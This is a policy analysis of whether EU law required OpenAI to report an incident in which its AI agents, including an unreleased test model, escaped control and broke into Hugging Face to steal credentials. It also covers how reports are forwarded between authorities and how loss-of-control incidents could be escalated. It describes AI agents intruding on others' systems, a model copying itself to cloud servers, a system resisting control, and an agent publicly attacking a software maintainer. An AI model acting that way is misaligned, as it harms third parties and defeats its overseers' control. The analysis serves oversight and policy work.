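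Sharing this material might have helped to find the other cases, though it would not have helped Hugging Face, which had already contained the intrusion. If the AI Office had asked OpenAI in July for a short description of how its agents behaved on other people's servers, and had sent it to the CSIRTs, these national teams could have asked operators of software registries and other public sites to search their logs for similar activity. RubyGems had been a target in May, and the agents had used the wiki in the spring, so the evidence was probably already there. Instead, independent researchers published both cases in September. The Office may have done this quietly, or it may have had good reasons not to, including doubts about what OpenAI's report allowed it to share.

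### Whether OpenAI had to report at all

This sharing can begin only after a company files a report, and experts disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident. The first dispute is whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer is still testing.

Küsters, who works on digital policy at the European think tank cep, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the reporting duty. The first reason is that Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model is placed on the market or put into service, and the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased and in an internal test. The second is that the duty in Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models already on the market. Küsters concludes that such a case has no clear reporting channel to the AI Office.

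The Act's definitions support this reading. As Huxiu points out, the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. So even without Article 2(8), OpenAI could argue that its unreleased model was not yet a general-purpose AI model under the Act. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to development and testing.

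However, this argument applies only to an unreleased model, and two models were involved. The Digital SME Alliance describes one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a released product available in Europe, whose provider has to report serious incidents. OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, but a supporting role for GPT-5.6 Sol could still be enough to require a report. Article 3(49) includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly, and the Code's test is only whether the model's involvement was reasonably likely.

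The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 earlier in July, before it disclosed the breach. If the launch also came before the intrusion, OpenAI was testing a model already on the market, and the exemption for testing before release would not apply to that model. If the intrusion came first, Küsters' argument applies to both models.

The Commission takes a different view that doesn't depend on GPT-5.6. An official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Euronews noted that the incident also affected customers in the EU.

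This view makes more sense as policy than as a reading of the text. It is hard to see why a company should have to report an escape by the model it sells but not by a more capable one it is still testing. Article 2(8) also helps the Commission a little, because its exemption for testing doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and nobody at OpenAI planned to test a model on Hugging Face. The Commission can reasonably say that breaking into another company is no longer "testing", so the exemption ends when the model escapes. It still has to show that the reporting duty applies, even though nobody supplies an escaped model to the market. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent is put into service when it escapes.

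There are two other ways to bring the unreleased model under the Act. One is to show that OpenAI was already using it for more than tests. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that companies can't assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act's scope. OpenAI described this one as an internal research model, so what its staff did with it would matter. The other way is to focus on the company, which is undoubtedly a provider of systemic-risk models. Article 55(1)(c) requires such providers to report serious incidents and doesn't specify that a released model must have caused them. A court might find this reading too broad, since the rest of Article 55 concerns the risks of particular models.

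The position is simpler under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Its incident-reporting commitment covers a model's entire life, including the period before release. A signatory that stayed silent about an escape during testing would have trouble reconciling its silence with that commitment. But a company could leave the Code or, like Meta, never sign it.

Even if the Act covers the model, the incident has to be serious. The agents stole credentials from Hugging Face, but nobody died and no critical infrastructure suffered irreversible damage. According to GovAI, California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting under the state's own law. The Commission could argue that the intrusion seriously harmed Hugging Face's property or, if the agents reached personal data, that it breached data protection law, which protects a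 fundamental right. The Code is again clearer, because the intrusion fits its category of serious cybersecurity breaches.

The case for a duty to report the wiki incident is much weaker because, as Hennis argues, the incident doesn't obviously fit any of the Act's four harms. The AI Office could still learn of it from a company's risk management documents, though probably too late to warn anyone. Under the Code, near misses are among the reasons for a signatory to reassess its safety framework and update its report on a model, and the Office receives both.

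Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The facts support both conclusions. A released model was involved, the intrusion affected customers in the EU, and it was serious enough to fall under the Code's deadlines. An escape at another company could easily involve only an unreleased model and a victim outside Europe. Küsters' argument describes that future case well, but it is less convincing for Hugging Face because it leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol.

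Companies test their most capable models before release, so some of the most serious escapes are likely to happen when the duty to report is least certain. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission anyway, but both had signed the Code, and the Hugging Face intrusion was already public when OpenAI took responsibility. A company that hadn't signed, and whose victim hadn't noticed anything, could follow Küsters' reading and tell nobody, which would leave the AI Office with nothing to pass on.

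## Forwarding rules in other EU laws and proposals for AI incidents

The AI Office has no duty to pass on the reports it receives about models, but authorities under several other EU laws do. NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act require some sharing of cyber incident reports. The finance rules are the most useful comparison because they specify whom the first recipient must tell, who decides whether other countries need to know, and what those countries must then do.

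### The forwarding duty in finance

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), formally *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), is the EU's law on computer failures and cyberattacks in finance. The European Commission estimates in its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) that DORA covers about 21,000 companies.

Under Article 19, a bank or insurer reports a major incident to its national financial regulator. If several national regulators supervise the company, the country has to choose one of them to receive the reports, as set out in Springlex's *Reporting of major ICT-related incidents and voluntary notification of significant cyber threats* (2022). Article 19(6), which Advisera's *DORA Chapter 3 Article 19* reproduces, then requires that regulator to give details of the incident "in a timely manner" to other bodies, depending on their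 responsibilities:

- the European supervisory authority for banking (EBA), securities markets (ESMA) or insurance and pensions (EIOPA);
- the European Central Bank (ECB), if the company is a bank, a payment institution or an electronic money institution;
- the country's authorities, contact points or CSIRTs under NIS2;
- the authorities that wind up failing banks, in some cases only if the incident threatens critical functions;
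- other relevant public authorities under national law.

Under Article 19(7), the European supervisory authority and the ECB assess whether the incident is relevant to regulators in other Member States. They do this together with the regulator that received the report and in consultation with ENISA. Relevance depends on whether the cause lies in another Member State or the incident has had a significant impact there, for example on customers or a branch. If the incident is relevant, the supervisory authority must notify the regulators in those countries as soon as possible. Those regulators must then, where appropriate, take the measures needed to protect the immediate stability of the financial system.

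Suppose a faulty software update stops card payments at a bank in Vienna that has many customers in Slovakia. The bank sends one report to Austria's regulator, the FMA, which gives the details to the EBA, the ECB and the Austrian cybersecurity authorities. The EBA and the ECB, rather than the bank, decide whether the incident is relevant to Slovakia. If it is, the EBA notifies the Slovak regulator, which can ask the banks it supervises whether they use the same software.

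Under the rules in Advisera's *Details of major incidents to be shared with other competent authorities*, the financial regulators at both stages receive as much information as the bank's original report contained, "without any anonymisation". According to FMA's *DORA*, the regulator also confirms receipt of every report to the bank and may offer it feedback, including anonymised intelligence on similar threats.

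| Question | DORA, Article 19 | AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report first? | The national financial regulator | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national competent authorities |
| Whom must that recipient tell? | The European supervisory authority and, as applicable, the ECB, NIS2 bodies and others | Nobody |
| Who judges whether other countries need to know? | The European supervisory authority and the ECB, in consultation with ENISA | The provider, when it decides whether a national report is appropriate; the AI Office may also do so |
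| What must those countries' authorities do? | Take necessary measures, where appropriate | Nothing specific |
| How much do other authorities receive? | As much as the original report, for financial regulators | Whatever the provider or the AI Office decides to send |

DORA also contains some vague wording. "In a timely manner" doesn't specify a number of hours, and "as applicable" leaves the regulator to work out which bodies need the details. But the regulator must still forward the report, whereas the AI Office can keep the reports it receives.

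The EU couldn't copy the list of recipients unchanged into the AI Act. A bank's incident nearly always concerns the same financial regulators and cybersecurity bodies, whereas one model incident may concern the police and the next a public health agency. A rule for AI would have to choose recipients based on the type of harm, for example by sending information about a cyberattack to the CSIRTs of the affected countries. The AI Office could judge which countries are affected, as the EBA does for banks.

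Such a rule wouldn't make the provider report any sooner. In the invented attack on hospitals in Kraków and Porto, forwarding the report within the hour would still leave the two CSIRTs five days behind the attacker. A forwarding duty would help during an attack only if the provider also had a much shorter deadline for its first notice, perhaps the 24 hours that NIS2 gives the hospitals.

### The single entry point for incident reports

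In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. This would be a website, run by ENISA, where companies would submit reports required under several laws. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides for national officials, lists five: NIS2, DORA, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the directive on the resilience of critical entities and the rules on electronic identity.

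The AI Act isn't on the list. *Regulatory Simplification*, an analysis by the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, also notes that the proposal does not yet include AI incidents. The Commission planned to add more laws in a second stage, but the examples in A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Digital Omnibus Package and launches consultation* are energy and aviation. An Article 55 report would therefore still go through EU SEND.

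Cost is unlikely to prevent the AI Act from being added to the entry point. The Commission's staff estimated that the entry point would cost €6 million to build and €500,000 for each law added later. But adding the AI Act would not by itself get a report to a CSIRT, because the entry point would deliver reports only to the recipients that each law already names. According to the Commission's slides, the proposal does not change which authorities receive reports, or their roles and powers.

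The proposal deals mainly with the burden on companies. In a survey that the Commission cites, 82% of organisations had to notify more than one authority of a cybersecurity incident, and 21% had to notify five. Businesses asked for a system in which they "report once" and authorities share the result. The Commission's staff estimated that one report costs about €440, based on 12 hours of work, and predicted that the entry point would save companies €41.5 million a year.

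That saving assumes companies report all the incidents they suffer, which the staff estimate at 188,800 a year. ENISA's database collected only 1,340 reports in 2024, and with that many reports the saving would be about €295,000. The gap overstates under-reporting, because many incidents are too minor to report. Still, the Commission considers under-reporting a long-standing problem and expects a simpler system to reduce it.

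In March 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden objected to collecting the reports at EU level. Their *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* argued that a database of weaknesses in all 27 countries would be a very significant security risk, and that a failure of the website could interrupt reporting everywhere. The governments also pointed out that a company reporting an attack often needs help from the CSIRT it reports to, which has spent years earning its trust. They proposed that ENISA run only an information website, which would store no reports and direct companies to the right authority.

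This largely prevailed among the governments. More than a dozen Member States supported a compromise along these lines from Cyprus, which then held the Council's presidency, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position would replace the single EU entry point with one in each Member State, plus an information point at EU level, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported. It also includes provisions on notifying cross-border incidents, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

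Even if the Commission's version survived, the entry point could take 18 months to open after the law entered into force, plus up to six more if the website didn't work properly. If the law entered into force in March 2027, the entry point would open between September 2028 and March 2029.

The Council's version would suit AI reports less well, because they go mainly to an EU body and national entry points would only add a step. The information website could still help. The six governments wanted it to map all mandatory incident reporting, national and EU, with links to the competent authorities. If ENISA included the AI Act on it, a provider trying to warn Poland or Portugal would at least know whom to contact.

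### Which reports deserve wider attention

If the AI Office started forwarding reports, it would need a way to identify the urgent ones. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out criteria for deciding which incidents call for an international response and tests them on ten incidents. That is a narrower question than which incidents another authority should hear about.

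The researchers started with 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety. They kept eight, which an official would work through in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident, and how confident can one be?
2. Do existing rules exclude this type of incident, such as military use?
3. Did the model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take its weights, or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these triggers escalation, whether or not harm has followed.
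4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the official assesses them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach at least level 4 on a five-level scale of severity?
6. Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

There are three possible results. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate their response, "alert" means that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary. The result was "escalate" for five of the ten incidents, "alert" for two and "discard" for three.

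| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | It met the third criterion |
| Users of Grok made sexualised images of people without consent, up to about 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
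| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with generative AI | Escalate | A pattern that crossed borders and did lasting damage |
| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate | The same |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | A near miss |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | A sign of wider risk, but below the threshold for escalation |
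| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use ricin | Discard | Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which the AI's role was clear, and less well where harm built up gradually. On the detailed scale, the Grok images and the psychological harm both reached level 3 in several categories of harm but level 4 in none. The researchers still chose to escalate both because they judged the combined effect to be severe. Another team that applied the scale strictly might have reached a different result for these two of the five escalated incidents.

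### Four faults in the rules

The researchers used these cases to identify four faults in current reporting rules, including the AI Act and SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models.

The first fault is that the rules usually apply only after harm occurs. A developer may know that someone has stolen its model or used it to work on a biological weapon, but not whether anyone has been hurt as a result. Gomez and colleagues argue for acting before there is proof of harm when the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its consequences. Governments already do this for some diseases. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

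This criticism applies more to the Act than to the Code of Practice, which covers the theft of model weights but not a planned biological attack.

The second is that the rules treat each incident separately, so several minor incidents don't add up to a serious one under the Code. A million similar fake images do a great deal of damage, even though one alone may do little. DORA handles this better. The FMA explains that smaller incidents with the same root cause can together count as a major incident if they occur at least twice within six months.

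The third fault is that some thresholds are hard to apply. To recognise a breach of fundamental rights law, a developer would have to identify all the relevant obligations and work out what a breach of each would look like in its data. SB 53's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, are clear but very high. The researchers prefer DORA's measurable thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, two affected Member States or 24 hours of disruption. These would help with a faulty chatbot, but not with a stolen model that nobody has used yet.

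The fourth fault concerns harm with no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. Reporting every conversation would be useless, but so is a system that never detects the problem. The researchers suggest tracking the usual rate of such harm and reporting abnormal rises, much as banks do with fraud losses. Companies would first have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic currently publish figures for overlapping but different problems.

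### What the study implies for forwarding

The AI Office can only pass on what it receives, so a forwarding duty tied to the Act's definition of a serious incident would have the same gaps as the definition. Based on the third criterion, the EU could draw up a short list of events that providers must always report and the Office must always pass on, such as stolen weights or help with a biological weapon. The list would probably have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, since OpenAI had lost control of its models. The German wiki is harder to classify, because the coding agent that attacked a maintainer rated only an alert under the criteria.

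The second fault matters for how the Office uses its own files. The Office is the only public body that receives reports from all the major providers under the Act, so it can notice when two companies describe the same method of attack. A CSIRT later warned about that method would learn more than either provider could have told it.

The distinction between escalating and alerting would also be useful within the EU. For most incidents, a short alert to the authorities concerned would be enough. The Office could reserve phone calls and joint meetings for the few incidents that several countries have to handle together.

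However, the "discard" label is a poor guide to which incidents should be forwarded. If a chatbot causes one death in Denmark, the incident may need no international response, but the Danish authorities still need to know about it. The school shooting is a clearer example. Gomez and colleagues discarded it because AI did not cause the attack, but OpenAI's systems had allegedly flagged the user's violent conversations beforehand. The police could have used that information whatever the cause of the attack. A forwarding rule should therefore depend on who can act on the information as well as what the AI did.

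Better forwarding from the AI Office would not reveal everything either. Intelligence services, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian campaigns, and the researchers conclude that even complete data from every AI developer would not have been enough. In such cases, national authorities have to inform the Office.

The results don't show how well the criteria would work in daily use. The researchers chose the ten cases to cover different kinds of risk, so five out of ten is not an estimate of how many real reports would need escalation. The same team wrote and applied the criteria, and had no independent list of correct answers to check its results against. All ten incidents were already public, so the exercise can't show what the criteria would miss among incidents that only a provider knows about. It also can't show how many false alarms the criteria would produce among ordinary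 reports, or whether an official who is tired or working outside office hours would reach the same result.

The researchers acknowledge that the sample is small and that other assessors might judge the cases differently. They recommend exercises with several organisations. The AI Office could run one with ENISA and a few CSIRTs, using an invented report that lacks some of the nine items, and time how long a usable warning takes to reach the right people.

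### Crisis planning and staff

Mengesha and colleagues argue that states must know well in advance who will act on a warning, and with what authority, resources and expertise. They give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud servers. Officials can already work out who would detect this, which agency would be responsible and what powers that agency would need to have the servers shut down, without predicting when or whether it will happen.

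In their pilot, Mengesha and colleagues also found that mobilising institutions would help without serious side effects in more scenarios than almost any other measure they rated. But it was decisive in only 4% of scenarios, while containing the deployed model was decisive in 32%. The figures are only illustrative, but they fit cases where an authority knows about an attack that only a provider or cloud company can stop. A list of whom to notify is more useful if it includes those companies.

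*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes measures that can be prepared before an incident. Accidental losses of control would trigger automatic "circuit breakers", similar to the rules that halt trading when share prices collapse. For a system that deliberately resists control, Gruetzemacher recommends planned steps of increasing severity, from isolating parts of a network to shutting down critical infrastructure. The proposal intentionally leaves out detection and verification. Incident reports would have to fill part of that gap, and a false report could do serious harm if it led someone to shut down a network.

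Pour Demain and other groups called for model evaluations in an open letter. Staff with the skills to run them could also test whether a provider's explanation of an incident is correct before others rely on it. The posts that the Commission expects to fill during 2027 should help. But a CSIRT shouldn't have to wait for a full evaluation. The Office could send an early warning marked as unverified and correct it later, which is how NIS2 treats a hospital's first report.

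### Objections to wider forwarding

The six governments' concern about security applies to AI reports too, because more recipients mean more chances of a leak. The Commission's answer for the entry point was that ENISA would have to meet strict security requirements and test the system before using it. EU legislators will accept some risk, since financial regulators share full reports under DORA. But a bank's account of a failed update is much less dangerous than a working method for getting a model to help with a weapon. For AI, it would be safer to require the Office to forward only a summary without the secrets.

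Too many reports could cause important ones to be missed. This is unlikely if the duty covers only serious incidents with the most advanced models, since it would then apply to far fewer companies than DORA does. Volume becomes a problem if the EU also follows the advice to collect near misses and gradual harms. A provider with hundreds of millions of users could produce more near-miss reports than any CSIRT could read. The AI Office would then have to filter them and forward only patterns and urgent cases.

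Companies complain that reporting takes time away from dealing with the incident, and the Commission agrees that this can make everyone less safe. This supports forwarding between authorities, because if the AI Office has to inform the CSIRTs, the provider can send one report and go back to dealing with the incident, for example by closing accounts. Some duplication would move to the authorities, since a CSIRT might hear about the same attack from both a hospital and the Office. That seems acceptable because the hospital and the provider each know things that the other doesn't.

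It is hardest to judge how much less candid providers would be if their reports circulated more widely. Nobody appears to have measured whether banks have written less detailed reports since DORA required regulators to share them. Banks are also used to close supervision, so evidence about them might not apply to AI companies.

The EU could reduce the risk by barring recipients from using a forwarded AI report to penalise the provider, while leaving the Commission free to investigate. International aviation rules similarly require investigations of near misses without assigning blame, as Gomez and colleagues note. The AI Office could also send providers anonymised intelligence about similar threats, as the FMA may do for banks. A company that learned from the Office how an attacker had got past a competitor's safeguards would have a practical reason to describe its own incidents fully.
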